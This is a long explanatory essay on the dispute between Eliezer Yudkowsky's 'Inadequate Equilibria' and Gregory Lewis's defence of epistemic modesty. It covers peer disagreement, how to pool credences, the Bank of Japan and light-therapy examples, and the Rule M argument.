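# Yudkowsky's Case Against Modest Epistemology

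## What modesty asks for and why Lewis defends it

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and reasonable belief, have written a lot about how far a person should change their mind on learning that others disagree. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), the decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky takes up a practical form of this problem, asking when you should expect to do something better than people usually do it. He uses "modest epistemology", or "modesty", for views on which you should be very hesitant to take your own reasoning at face value when others disagree or the idea is new, and he thinks they are mistaken. Gregory Lewis, who was then researching biological catastrophes, defended an extreme version of modesty in an essay published within a day of the book's first chapter.

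A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 1. An epistemic peer is someone as likely as you to be right on a given question, and an epistemic superior is someone more likely to be right. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, imagines a mother who plans to bet on a fall in Google's share price. Her children could argue with her about Google's business, which would be an object-level argument, one about the evidence on the question itself. If she forecasts the price from the company's products and costs, she is taking an inside view. Her children could instead point out that she will be trading against hedge funds with better data, and that day traders seldom make much money. That is an outside view, a judgement from how similar cases or people have usually fared. Day traders are the reference class, the set of cases that count as similar. The children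 could also just tell her that the whole family thinks the bet is a bad idea.

Some modesty is hard to reject. If you believe the bins go out on Thursday but see on Tuesday that every neighbour has put theirs out, you should at least doubt your memory. The dispute is about how far to extend this kind of doubt.

### From the majority to the experts

In *Philosophical Majoritarianism*, the software developer Hal Finney defended a strong form of modesty. He proposed starting from the average opinion of humanity on most questions and leaving it only for strong reasons. His argument represents everyone's opinions on a question as a bell curve, with the truth somewhere off the peak. The people whose opinions are closer to the truth than the average opinion all fall on one side of the peak, so they make up less than half the population, and most people would gain by adopting the average. For a given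 error in the average, the group that beats it shrinks as opinions spread out, which is why Finney expected the rule to work best where people's biases differ and largely cancel.

The picture shows what someone picked at random should do, so it doesn't cover a person with good grounds for thinking they belong to the smaller, more accurate group. Finney allowed for such exceptions, but warned that overconfidence leads us to rate our own opinions as better justified than they are.

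Lewis asks for more than modesty as a default. Under his thesis, which may be called strong modesty, your own conviction should count no more than that of one other peer, and less than an expert's. He looks for the people who plausibly count as experts on a question and believes what they believe if they converge. If they don't, you should have little confidence in any answer, however convincing one side looks to you. On this view, someone who reads macroeconomics for a few months and sides with one school has learned almost nothing about which school is right. An outsider would barely adjust on hearing that one more amateur had joined that camp, and you should adjust no more when the amateur is you. Where the experts are far ahead, Lewis compares your brain to a sundial and theirs to an atomic clock, since the sundial adds nothing once you have read the clock.

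Lewis means an idealised consensus. Most people believe in God, yet he puts the probability of theism at 0.1, because believers did not reach their belief independently and because better-informed people tend towards atheism. He goes no lower because some very good thinkers are religious. Carl Shulman, a fellow researcher, had pressed him for numbers in awkward cases, including cold fusion, which Lewis puts at one in 100,000. Moving from a headcount to a figure like 0.1 takes a lot of judgement about who is biased and who copied whom, and Lewis admits in a note that such corrections leave room for fudging.

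### Why peers should not stay apart

Part of modesty's appeal comes from a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. It concerns two people who reason perfectly by Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. If they have the same prior, meaning the same credences before seeing any evidence, and their present credences in some claim are common knowledge, then those present credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended the result to various weaker assumptions, under which two people with the same prior can keep disagreeing only through some failure of reasoning or honesty.

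Real people rarely meet these conditions. They start from different assumptions, they have only a rough idea of what others think, and they sometimes misreport their own views. The theorem also doesn't determine which probability the two people will agree on. Lewis repeats an example of Finney's in which two coins have both landed heads and each of us has seen a different one. We each report a probability of 1/2 that both are heads. I can infer from your report that your coin landed heads, and you can infer from mine that my coin did too, so we both move to 1, which is not between our two reports.

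Lewis's own argument is simpler. Adam and Beatrice are perfect peers who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They talk until each knows every consideration the other has, and at the end Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver knows nothing about trees, only the two credences and that Adam and Beatrice are peers. He has no reason to favor either, so his best estimate is 0.6. Over ten thousand such disagreements, averaging their credences would give him a smaller error than regularly siding with Adam or with Beatrice. But Adam and Beatrice know everything Oliver knows. Adam may find the leaf shapes decisive and be baffled that Beatrice doesn't, but she is equally baffled by him, and because they are peers, each is equally likely to be the one misreading the leaves. The right credence given the evidence can't depend on which of them you are, so both should move to 0.6.

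Lewis replies to the natural objection that Adam, unlike Oliver, has seen the leaves. He says that Adam's 0.8 already reflects the leaves, along with everything else Adam takes to bear on the question, and that it went into the average at full weight. If Adam arrives at 0.6 and then moves back towards his own reading, he counts that reading twice. For instance, averaging 0.6 with 0.8 again gives 0.7, which is what he would have got by giving himself three times Beatrice's weight at the start, and nothing in the story justifies that extra weight.

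The case for pooling gets stronger with more people. Suppose many people guess how many sweets are in a jar, and their guesses scatter around the true number with a standard deviation of 60. The typical error of the average is 60 divided by the square root of the number of guessers, so about 19 sweets with ten people and 6 with a hundred. This depends on the guesses centring on the truth and the errors being independent. If everyone overlooks the same false bottom in the jar, averaging doesn't correct the mistake. Even with a moderate correlation of 0.25 between any two guessers' errors, the typical error of the average never falls below half that of a single guess, however large the crowd. Experts who trained in the same departments and read the same journals probably share many of their errors.

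### Averaging or multiplying

People who agree to combine their credences must still decide how. *Challenges of Majoritarianism*, an early reply to Finney on the same blog, begins its list of problems with whether the average should be linear or geometric. A stronger objection is that any average is the wrong rule when people have independent evidence, and that they should multiply their odds instead.

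Odds are the probability for a claim divided by the probability against it, so Adam's 0.8 is odds of 4:1 and Beatrice's 0.4 is odds of 2:3. Under Bayes's rule, each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own factor. If Adam and Beatrice both began at even odds and then looked at different things, the factor is 4:1 for what he saw and 2:3 for what she saw. Together these give odds of 8:3, which justify a probability of 8/11, or about 0.73. If only a fifth of the trees in this wood are oaks, however, both began at 1:4, and what Beatrice saw is evidence for an oak because it raised her probability from 0.2 to 0.4. Multiplying their odds would then count the shared starting point twice, so the calculation has to divide by it once, which gives 32:3, or a probability of about 0.91.

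The philosopher Kenny Easwaran and colleagues developed a rule of this kind called Upco. It avoids some odd results of repeated averaging, such as answers that depend on the order of the steps. If Adam averages his 0.8 first with a 0.4 and then with a 0.2, he ends at 0.4, but in the other order he ends at 0.45. Multiplication gives the same answer in either order. Upco also allows agreement to raise confidence. If five people, starting from even odds, each reach 0.8 on separate evidence, their combined confidence should be 0.999, while averaging would leave it at 0.8.

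The right rule depends on why the numbers differ. In Lewis's original oak case, Adam and Beatrice have pooled all their evidence and differ only in how they weigh it. Multiplying would count the same evidence twice, so something close to 0.6 is sensible. If instead Adam examined the leaves, Beatrice examined the bark, and they exchange only their numbers, multiplying is right. In most actual disagreements the evidence is partly shared, so neither formula fits exactly.

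Lewis makes a mistake about the second situation, in which Adam and Beatrice cannot talk and learn only each other's credences. He holds that they should still meet in the middle, because neither has reason to think they know something the other doesn't. That is a reason for them to end up at the same number, but not for that number to be 0.6, since 0.73 treats them just as equally. Lewis concedes in a note that straight averaging "doesn't quite work", but he expects a more exact rule to give effectively the same results, which is hard to accept given the example of the five people at 0.999. Still, the mistake undermines his arithmetic more than his thesis. When you multiply odds with many peers, their odds usually outweigh yours, so your own conviction again counts as one among many.

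### Impressions and the worry about discovery

Lewis raises the objection that if everyone deferred, it seems nobody would look at the evidence, and the consensus would stop improving. He answers that people should keep two credences. One is the credence "by my lights", which is what the evidence suggests to you alone. The other is your credence all things considered, after you have weighed other people's views. The distinction was about a decade old. Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, had complained that there was no good word for the opinion a person would have held if others hadn't talked them out of it, and thought that opinion was arguably the more useful one to know. Claire Zabel (2017), in *Comment on 'In defence of epistemic modesty'*, offered a handier word, "impression", which she had heard others use.

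Keeping impressions separate from all-things-considered credences also prevents double counting. Suppose Adam's impression is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Beatrice modestly moves to 0.6 and announces it, while Adam still announces 0.8. Charlie, whose own impression is 0.4, averages the three numbers and gets 0.6, but the average of the three impressions is 0.53. Charlie has counted Adam's impression one and a half times, because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes it. Lewis therefore recommends that people publish their impressions and mostly keep their all-things-considered credences to themselves.

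A researcher can then develop an unpopular theory, argue for it in public and look for evidence in its favour, while believing it is probably false. Lewis holds up as a model the economist Scott Sumner, who argues for his own view of monetary policy but writes that anyone made dictator should carry out the consensus policy instead. Marc-Kevin Daoust, in *Should Agents Be Immodest?*, makes a related point about juries. If 99 jurors vote independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Every juror should trust the majority over themselves, but the majority is that reliable only because the jurors keep voting on their own judgment.

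This answers the logical worry, but a psychological one remains, because it may be hard to spend years on an idea you expect to fail. Lewis grants that groundbreaking researchers may need to be overconfident. He would have the community treat this as a drawback to be moderated and leave the weighing up to better-calibrated people. Zabel had a different concern. Few people outside these circles distinguish their impressions from their beliefs, so a call for modesty may lead them to announce the consensus and leave out their impressions. Others would then lack the information they need for pooling.

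### The order of events

The dates don't support reading either Lewis's essay or Yudkowsky's book as a reply to the other. Yudkowsky posted his first chapter to the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, at 22:02 UTC on 28 October 2017. Lewis's essay followed at 19:15 the next day, according to the October archive at GreaterWrong (2017), which mirrors the forum. Lewis almost certainly had a draft already, since twenty-one hours is too little time to write such a long piece and collect comments from the ten people he thanks. The chapters that attack modesty at length came out in November. GreaterWrong's (2017) listing for LessWrong, the forum of the rationalist community around Yudkowsky, has "Blind Empiricism" on the 12th, "Against Modest Epistemology" on the 14th and "Status Regulation and Anxious Underconfidence" on the 16th. *Epistemic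 modesty* (2017), a blog post prompted by the book, was already finished when its writer found that Lewis had made very similar points a few days earlier.

Lewis never names Yudkowsky or the book, but he does answer the general claim that the world is mad enough for a clever outsider to beat. He grants that expertise can be missing where one would expect it. Public health experts, for example, know a great deal about smoking but much less about nicotine. He also grants that experts can have bad incentives. But a drug company that wants favourable trial results still gets them more easily if the drug works, so even a compromised field tends towards the truth. And once you exclude the compromised experts, there are usually others who know more than you do.

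In the comments under his essay, Lewis called the book's two main examples, Yudkowsky's criticism of the Bank of Japan and a home-made light treatment for winter depression, "pretty weak". He also reduced the dispute to two claims that an opponent of modesty must establish. The first is that in a reasonably large number of cases, the apparent experts do so badly that a careful outsider could be expected to do better. The second is that the outsider can reliably tell which cases those are. If either claim fails, Lewis thinks people may still investigate as though their hunch were right, but should believe the experts in the meantime.

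## When failing institutions justify trusting your own judgement

Yudkowsky argues that a careful outsider can sometimes do better than the apparent experts, but he starts with the stock market, where outsiders almost never do. He thinks modern civilization estimates the short-term relative prices of heavily traded shares better than it estimates anything else. Investment firms hire people with physics doctorates to look for mispriced shares, pay them more when they succeed, and find out quickly whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can trade on it without asking permission, and the trades push the price towards its proper level. So if you think Microsoft shares will rise by 5 per cent in the next two months, you are probably wrong, because someone better equipped would have bought them already. An economist would call the price efficient, meaning that you can't predict its average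 change.

This reasoning depends on people being able to profit from a correction. Traders who think a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. Nobody can do that with a particular house. Suppose 20,000 people believe that prices in a town can only rise, and 10,000 houses are for sale. Sceptics can refuse to buy, but the enthusiasts will keep bidding against each other and prices will stay too high. An outsider may see this as clearly as a fund manager does, but neither can make money from it. Yudkowsky calls such a market inexploitable, though it isn't efficient.

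He extends the idea from money to other things that people want, such as medical treatments. A part of society is "adequate" at producing some good if it has already taken the obvious cheap opportunities to produce it. Civilizational inadequacy is his thesis that important institutions often fail in ways an informed outsider can spot, because nobody is both able and rewarded to fix the failure. The argument from there to trusting your own judgement has four steps:

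1. A visible error tends to disappear when people can correct it and gain by doing so.
2. In many institutions, the people who could correct an error would gain little, and the people who would gain can't act.
3. Visible errors can therefore last for years in those institutions.
4. So an institution's persistence with a policy is weak evidence that the policy is right, and ordinary evidence against it may be enough to convince you.

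Suppose you read a critique that you would be four times as likely to come across if an institution were wrong as if it were right. If you started by giving the institution a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, you should now give it about 17 per cent. If you started at 50 per cent, you should now be at 80. Analysing the institution's incentives matters because it affects where you start. Bad incentives only mean that neither competence nor incompetence would be much of a surprise, as Yudkowsky says of the Bank of Japan, and don't show that an institution is wrong.

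Yudkowsky's main example of how failures persist is the intravenous feeding of babies who can't digest food normally. For decades, the fat in the standard American mixture came from soybean oil, which he blames for liver damage and deaths. He quotes a trial in which 18 of 49 babies on soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 4 of 42 on fish oil. He explains the failure partly by the fact that decision-makers often don't benefit from deciding well. Journals reward discoveries, so researchers would get little credit for the large confirming study that might have settled the matter. Another cause is information that people can't credibly pass on. Someone who knows about the danger sounds much like anyone else raising an alarm, just as an honest used-car seller sounds like a dishonest one.

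The remaining cause is a bad Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better for themselves by changing only their own behaviour. Universities hire people who publish in prestigious journals, so researchers compete to publish there, which keeps the journals prestigious. A researcher who ignored the journals to do more useful work might not get hired. Yudkowsky thinks one altruist in the right place can often overcome one such obstacle, but that two at once are much harder to overcome.

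### Telling real failures from imagined ones

Yudkowsky warns that this kind of analysis is easy to misuse. Anyone who relaxes their self-scepticism even slightly can argue that almost any institution is inadequate, whether or not it is. For example, one could explain the feeding scandal by supposing that parents don't really care about their babies, but that is hard to square with the parents who drove for hours every month to buy the fish-oil mixture from a hospital in Boston. Yudkowsky recommends checking the predictions of such theories and betting real money on them. He estimates that a person might substantially improve on their civilization's knowledge between zero and two times in a lifetime, but can pick the right side in an existing dispute between experts much more often.

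An exchange among readers of Yudkowsky's first chapter shows how a plausible story can mislead. One reader was thinking of buying new iPhones on the day of release and reselling them in Argentina, where they cost more than anywhere else. The reader thought others weren't already doing this because few people speak good enough Spanish and are willing to queue at three in the morning. An Argentine reader who had looked into similar trades replied that import duties, value added tax and customs fees probably cancelled out the profit. Another reader pointed out that people in Beijing already resell phones from Hong Kong, and that competition keeps their margins low.

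This is why Lewis asks both whether expert failures are common and whether outsiders can reliably spot them. Suppose experts are wrong in 10 of every 100 disputes. You notice 8 of those failures, but you also see failure in 18 of the 90 disputes where the experts are right. You will reject the experts 26 times and be right only 8 times, even though you detect failures fairly well. If the experts were wrong in 40 disputes out of 100 and your skill were the same, you would reject them 44 times and be right 32 times. The theory of incentives makes it plausible that failures are common in some fields, but you can't learn your own rate of false alarms from it. *Book review*, a generally friendly post about the book on the blog Bayesian Investor, asks people who claim to detect such failures for decent evidence that they are above average at it. Yudkowsky's two main examples are a small part of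 the evidence needed.

### The Bank of Japan

Before 2013, Yudkowsky believed that Japan's central bank was creating too little money and that this was costing the country trillions of dollars in lost growth. He got this view from economists who blogged, above all Scott Sumner. Some of them had made correct predictions, and he found their reasoning sound as far as he could follow it. When he mentioned the view in a draft paper, a friend he calls John asked how he could know. John said that Japan's shrinking and ageing population, the small number of women in work, and heavy regulation could also explain a slump. He added that macroeconomists have little data and a poor record of prediction.

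Yudkowsky saw nothing strange in the Bank of Japan making a large mistake. Only the Bank could change the money supply, and its governors would earn no bonus if the economy grew. Investors might know that the policy was wrong, but Japanese share prices already reflected their knowledge, and trading on it would not change the policy.

Less than a month after the exchange with John, the policy changed. Fujita, Iiboshi and Shintani (2026), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Unconventional Monetary Policy in Japan*, describe how the Bank, under its new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, announced the change on 4 April 2013. It promised to double both the monetary base (cash plus the deposits that banks hold at the central bank) and its holdings of long-term government bonds, to raise inflation to 2 per cent. Share prices rose by 2.2 per cent that day, and the yen fell by slightly more against the dollar. Yudkowsky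 reports that real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation, then grew by 2.3 per cent after trending downwards. He takes this as confirmation that a lack of money had been holding the economy back.

The growth figure is roughly right for the first year, but the trend is wrong. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, checked both against official data and found growth of about 2.0 per cent in 2013. Real GDP had not been falling beforehand, except during the Great Recession, and Barnett could see no clear change in its path after Kuroda took over. *Some Observations on the Efficacy of Monetary and Fiscal Policy*, a post on the blog Econbrowser, attributes a measurable part of the 2013 growth to government consumption and investment. The pace also did not last. Hausman and Wieland (2015) put growth from the end of 2012 to the middle of 2015 at 0.9 per cent a year,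 and found that the easing had clear effects on the yen and share prices but muted effects outside finance.

Comparing growth before and after 2013 can't isolate the effect of the policy, because we don't know what would have happened without it. The Bank of Japan tried to estimate this in a review of 25 years of monetary policy, published in December 2024. In a speech a week later, *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy*, Governor Ueda (2024) said the review had found that the easing boosted activity and prices "to some extent", with side effects that might still grow. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024) report in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* that the review concluded the easing had not been effective enough to anchor inflation at 2 per cent.

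Economists at the Bank have estimated the effect. Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, used the Bank's model of the economy to simulate a Japan without the new measures. They estimate that from 2013 to mid-2023 the measures kept real GDP 1.3 to 1.8 per cent higher on average, and inflation 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points higher. The GDP figure is a difference in the level of output, not in its annual growth rate. Fujita and colleagues estimated the effect of easing from three announcements that surprised investors, and got smaller figures of 1.0 per cent for GDP and 0.2 percentage points for inflation.

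Japan's economy produced about 5 trillion dollars a year in 2013. The Bank economists' estimate therefore comes to between 65 and 90 billion dollars a year, or 650 to 900 billion over a decade, and Fujita and colleagues' estimate comes to about 500 billion. These gains are large but fall short of trillions. The estimates also cover only what the Bank did, and since inflation stayed below target for years, a bolder policy might have achieved more. The claim about trillions is therefore untested rather than refuted. Sumner still thinks that Kuroda's policy raised real output and that the Bank's pessimists were wrong, but he considers "trillions of dollars" excessive. Barnett doesn't object to the Bank printing more money either.

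Another reading is that much less was wrong with Japan's economy to begin with. A reader of Yudkowsky's chapter pointed out that between 1992 and 2007, Japan's GDP per working-age adult grew by 1.4 per cent a year, against 2.0 per cent in the United States, where a financial bubble inflated the final figure. Unemployment in Japan never rose above 5.6 per cent. On these numbers, a good part of Japan's apparent stagnation was just a shortage of new workers. But a gap of 0.6 points a year compounds to about 9 per cent over fifteen years, so demography doesn't explain everything. Kiuchi (2025), who served on the Bank's board for five years from 2012, blames the underlying weakness on falling productivity growth, which monetary policy can't cure. Ueda, however, also describes a "chronic shortage of demand" that the easing helped to relieve, which is close to what the Bank's critics had been saying.

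So Yudkowsky was probably right about which direction policy should move and wrong about how clearly events had proved it. It is less obvious that he was being immodest. He notes that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank and that Ben Bernanke had written about its mistakes. Lewis argues that a modest person would have sided with these economists too. Once you have reason to doubt the Bank as an authority, you can prefer outside economists with good records of prediction even if you can't follow their arguments. A real test would need an amateur who rejected the Bank's policy based on their own economics, without support from any respected economist, and turned out to be right. Even then, Lewis says, one success would be weak evidence without a longer record.

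Yudkowsky answers that choosing between experts is also a skill, and far easier than becoming an expert. He compares it to picking the likely winner from four runners instead of winning the race. This fairly describes what he did, but it leaves him and Lewis with much less to disagree about. Lewis would choose by track records and the balance of expert opinion, while Yudkowsky would also give weight to whether the arguments made sense to him. Both methods gave the same answer in the Japanese case, so it can't show which is better.

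### The light bulbs

In the other example, Yudkowsky relied on his own reasoning rather than a respected economist's. His wife, Brienne, had severe seasonal affective disorder, a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a lightbox for an hour a day without success, but a stay in Chile, where she got more real sunlight, had worked. He concluded that she needed more light and hung 65 LED bulbs in the living room and another 65 in her bedroom, for about $600. He had looked for studies of the idea and found none, but he didn't take this as evidence against it, because he doubted that medical researchers would have tried even the first thing that occurred to him.

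Bulbs are rated in lumens, which measure all the visible light a source gives out, and lightboxes in lux, which measures how many lumens land on each square metre of a surface. A bulb that replaces an old 60-watt one gives about 800 lumens, so 65 of them give about 52,000. Spread evenly over a floor of 20 square metres, that would be 2,600 lux, and Yudkowsky puts the actual level in the flat at roughly 2,000. A standard lightbox delivers 10,000 lux to someone sitting close to it, about five times as much. Ten hours in the flat would still supply twice as much light in total as one hour at the box, though the total may not be what matters for depression.

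Yudkowsky reports that Brienne's symptoms mostly went away in the first winter and partly in the second, when she spent most of her time under fewer lights. She had no suicidal thoughts in the second winter, unlike in the years before the treatment. This is encouraging, but it concerns one person who knew what the lights were for, and depression can vary from winter to winter for other reasons. Yudkowsky would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably, and predicts only that it works often enough to be worth trying for other people with severe, treatment-resistant cases.

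In 2022, Sandkühler and colleagues published a small randomised trial that tested the idea, using about 100,000 lumens to light a whole room. For four weeks, patients with winter depression either spent at least six hours a day in a very bright room at home or sat for an hour a day at a 10,000-lux box. All 62 patients who began treatment stayed to the end, and both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. Within the bright-room group, patients exposed to more lux tended to improve more, though this came from an exploratory analysis. Because the trial had no untreated group, it can't show how much of the improvement was due to light. It also doesn't settle whether brighter light helps people like Brienne, who had not done well with a lightbox, because the trial's lightbox patients did.

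The trial partly supports Yudkowsky. A simple idea went without a published trial for years after he had tried it at home, which fits his low opinion of the research system. But if bright rooms work about as well as lightboxes for most patients, the system had missed a more convenient alternative, and perhaps a remedy for some difficult cases, rather than a generally better treatment.

This example also conflicts with expert opinion much less than the Japanese one does. No body of doctors had tested 130 bulbs and rejected them, so Yudkowsky was only declining to treat their silence as a judgement against the idea. He also didn't need to be confident that the bulbs would work to justify buying them. If relief from crippling depression is worth $20,000 to a family, a $600 test is worth the money at any chance of success above 3 per cent. Someone who deferred to medical opinion and gave the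 idea a 5 per cent chance should have bought the bulbs too. Lewis's modesty allows this, since testing a hunch doesn't require believing it. The example therefore supports running cheap experiments much more clearly than it supports confidently disagreeing with experts.

The calculation changes when trying a treatment risks more than the price of the equipment. If a home treatment also carried a 1 per cent chance of harm that the family would pay $100,000 to avoid, the expected cost would rise from $600 to $1,600, and the chance of success would have to exceed 8 per cent. That threshold might be much higher for a drug with unknown side effects, and then the accuracy of the person's estimate of success would matter a great deal.

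## The arguments against modesty as a general rule

Yudkowsky thinks people should put most of their effort into the object level. Someone estimating the odds that a home treatment will work, for example, should think mostly about the treatment and the illness, and spend less time asking how reliable they and the relevant authorities are. When people do ask about reliability, he thinks they should judge their own brain as they would judge anyone else's. If you made excuses for a bad idea last Tuesday, you should expect to do so again this Tuesday, just as you would expect it of another person with the same history. A fair comparison of this kind may show that the other person is more likely to be right, or that you are.

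Yudkowsky doesn't think Aumann's theorem supports deferring to other people beyond treating their opinions as evidence. Ideal Bayesians end up agreeing without aiming to, because each follows the evidence, including the other's opinion. He points out that an all-knowing being would have credences near 0 or 1, but nobody becomes wiser by pushing their own credences to the extremes. He thinks people who try to agree for the sake of agreeing make the same mistake.

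### When Yudkowsky defers

Yudkowsky does sometimes defer to a person whose reasons haven't convinced him. He once disagreed with Anna Salamon, a colleague who later ran the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills. They were discussing how to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort they have already spent and can't recover. He wanted to write a careful script for the leaders of local discussion groups, while she wanted to improvise a lesson with some volunteers and see what happened. He told her that most attempts to correct such biases fail, so he would learn little from seeing another fail. She understood the argument and still disagreed. They spent about two months on the script, and it failed badly when an experienced group leader tried it.

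Yudkowsky had heard Salamon's view and wrongly judged that he was more likely to be right. He had not kept count of which of them was usually right, but he concluded that he was no better than she was at telling which of two people is thinking more clearly. He became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. Yudkowsky had been sure that Bostrom would get nothing done in academia, but Bostrom then founded a research institute there.

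Yudkowsky argues that the usual forms of modesty wouldn't have helped him, because Salamon was neither a majority nor an established authority, and an outsider comparing their records would have sided with Yudkowsky. One reader objected that a sensible outsider would have sided with neither of them and asked an experienced teacher. Lewis could make the same objection, and he could also approve of deferring to Salamon, who had shown herself to be at least a peer. When someone hasn't yet shown this, Lewis would give their view equal weight if they seem equally able, while Yudkowsky would trust his own assessment of them until he has specific evidence that it is unreliable.

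He also answers the argument that people can't all be better than average at judging who is right. If the average person on the street were Salamon or Bostrom, he says, the world would look very different. That is probably true, but Lewis mostly asks people to defer to experts and peers, and someone can be well above average without matching an expert.

### Rule M and the evidence it leaves out

Yudkowsky once pressed a defender of modesty to make the view precise. The defender proposed thinking of each brain as a box that receives signals and produces opinions. Everyone gets their box at random, so nobody should start by assuming that theirs is more accurate than average. Yudkowsky replies that he never started from that assumption. He learned methods such as Bayes's rule, practised them, and saw how people performed without them. Defenders of modesty usually respond that any crackpot could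 say the same about their own methods.

He called the principle he saw behind this response Rule M. It applies to a broad belief X, such as "my way of reasoning is better than average", that people hold in different versions. In version X1 they trust the Bible, in X2 the words of Mohammed, and in X3 Bayes's rule, because people who break the laws of probability will accept sets of bets that are certain to lose. If the people who hold any version of X have an average fallibility of F, and most of them think their version is unlike the others and that they are less fallible than the rest, then under Rule M you should put your own fallibility at F. You may use only the fact that you hold some version of X, not the fact that you hold X3 or how fallible the holders of X3 are.

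Bayesian reasoning requires you to use all the evidence you have, a basic principle that Yudkowsky takes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, and Rule M breaks it. Imagine 100 people who each think they reason unusually well. Ten of them have spent years making predictions and scoring them, and they get 80 per cent of hard questions right. The other 90 get 30 per cent right, so the group averages 35 per cent. If you are one of the ten, the best estimate of your accuracy is 80 per cent, but under Rule M you would have to say 35. The other 90 people's confidence is a good reason to check your scores, but not to ignore them.

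Yudkowsky accepts that a crackpot could abuse the freedom to use such evidence. He cites Flon's law, a saying among programmers that no language will ever make it the least bit difficult to write bad code. He thinks any verbal rule for good thinking can also be misused, and that crackpots would ignore advice to be modest.

### Three absurd consequences

If all brains are receivers of equal standing, everyone should adopt humanity's average credence in God, which Yudkowsky supposes might be 80 per cent. When he put this to the defender of the receiver theory, the defender answered "just no". The lack of a majority for any particular God doesn't defeat the argument, just as the lack of a majority among physicists for any interpretation of quantum mechanics is no reason to reject quantum mechanics. A modest person could defer only to leading scientists, who mostly don't believe in God, but then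 a believer could defer only to priests. Yudkowsky concludes that even modest people take their own reasoning at face value at some point, if only when choosing whom to follow.

His next case is a machine far more intelligent than any human. Many patients in psychiatric hospitals have believed this of themselves, and all of them were wrong. Under Rule M, the first machine to believe it correctly should conclude that it was a psychiatric patient too. It might remember being built by engineers, but that wouldn't distinguish it from the patients, since a patient may remember being chosen by God. The conclusion is absurd because the machine could solve problems that no patient can solve. A modest person could accept this evidence, though, since outsiders could check the solutions and would also be convinced. So the example is a good objection to ignoring evidence about yourself, but it doesn't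 refute the demand that the evidence should also persuade other people.

The last case is about sleep. People sleep for about a third of their lives, and dreamers usually believe they are awake. Under Rule M, you can't appeal to what waking life is like, because a dreamer could make the same appeal. The rule therefore implies a probability of about 33 per cent that you are asleep now.

Bayes's rule gives a different answer. Your prior odds of being awake are 2:1. Suppose you read a sentence, look away, look back and seem to find the same words, and that this happens in 95 per cent of attempts when people are awake and 5 per cent of attempts in dreams, including those in which the dreamer misreads the result. The observation is 19 times as likely if you are awake, so the odds rise to 38:1, a probability of about 0.97. It doesn't matter that most dreamers would never try the test. Yudkowsky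 says that a rock can't use Bayes's rule to learn that it is a rock, but that he can still use it to learn that he isn't one.

The figure of 33 per cent is doubtful even if you accept Rule M. The relevant class is the occasions when someone thinks "I am awake", and the share of these that occur in dreams is not the share of time people spend asleep, because much of sleep is dreamless and dreamers may seldom consider the question. *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a LessWrong post, reports that its author sometimes wonders while awake whether this is a dream, and confidently decides that it isn't, but hardly ever does so while dreaming. If someone has the thought fifty times awake for every time in a dream, Rule M gives a probability of only about 2 per cent to being asleep. That is much less absurd, although the rule still wouldn't let you use the reading test.

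### Whether Lewis accepts Rule M

Lewis doesn't accept that everyone's views deserve equal weight. He reached his credence of 0.1 in God by giving some people's views more weight than others'. Most philosophers of religion are theists, for example, but he discounts their support because believers are more likely to take up the subject. He also lets people argue that they are better placed than the experts, provided they have a good answer to the question "How are you better?" Pointing out that economists predict badly is not enough if you have no better record, and neither is saying that ideology biases them, since it may bias amateurs just as much. He only rules out giving your own conviction extra weight.

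The philosopher David Christensen gives another argument for modesty that doesn't need Rule M. *Thoroughly Modest Believing* (Christensen 2026) cites an analysis of a large survey of philosophers, which suggests that any two of them are likely to disagree on roughly half of the survey's 100 questions. Their views don't fall into a few big schools. A philosopher who is right about most of these questions must therefore be extremely lucky or exceptionally talented. Philosophers may use everything they know about themselves to judge whether this is true of them, and most will still find little to set them apart from colleagues with the same training. Yudkowsky's charge that modesty discards evidence therefore doesn't apply to this argument. To resist it, a philosopher would need evidence of unusual ability, such as a good record on questions that people have since settled.

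### Who counts as a peer

A harder problem for Lewis is how to identify the peers and experts. Carl Shulman argued in the comments under Lewis's essay that this often takes a lot of object-level work. Physicists, for example, seem deeply divided over what quantum mechanics tells us about reality. Some hold that the parts of the quantum state we never observe are as real as the rest, some add new physics to pick out the part we do observe, and some decline to say what is real. There is less disagreement to explain once you realise that many physicists are declining to answer, but you have to learn some physics to realise this.

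Lewis discusses a similar case from the early 1940s, when experts on explosives would probably have denied that anyone could build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said it was possible. Which group you should have believed depends on whether the question was about explosives or physics. Lewis suggests looking for signs an outsider can see, such as whether one group changed its mind after talking to the other, or which group a third party with access to both believed. The American and German governments both sided with the physicists. He admits that this detective work starts to resemble an inside view, and that strong modesty performs worse the more of this work it requires.

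You could also judge people by their arguments on the question you disagree about. If two doctors seem equally reliable on back pain until one of them bases her advice on the phases of the moon, it makes sense to trust her less. Lewis is wary of going further and trusting people less just because they disagree with you, since someone who reasons like this will never find out when they are wrong. He imagines a crackpot who thinks there are no more real numbers than whole numbers, which mathematicians have disproved, and who concludes from their disagreement that mathematicians are fools.

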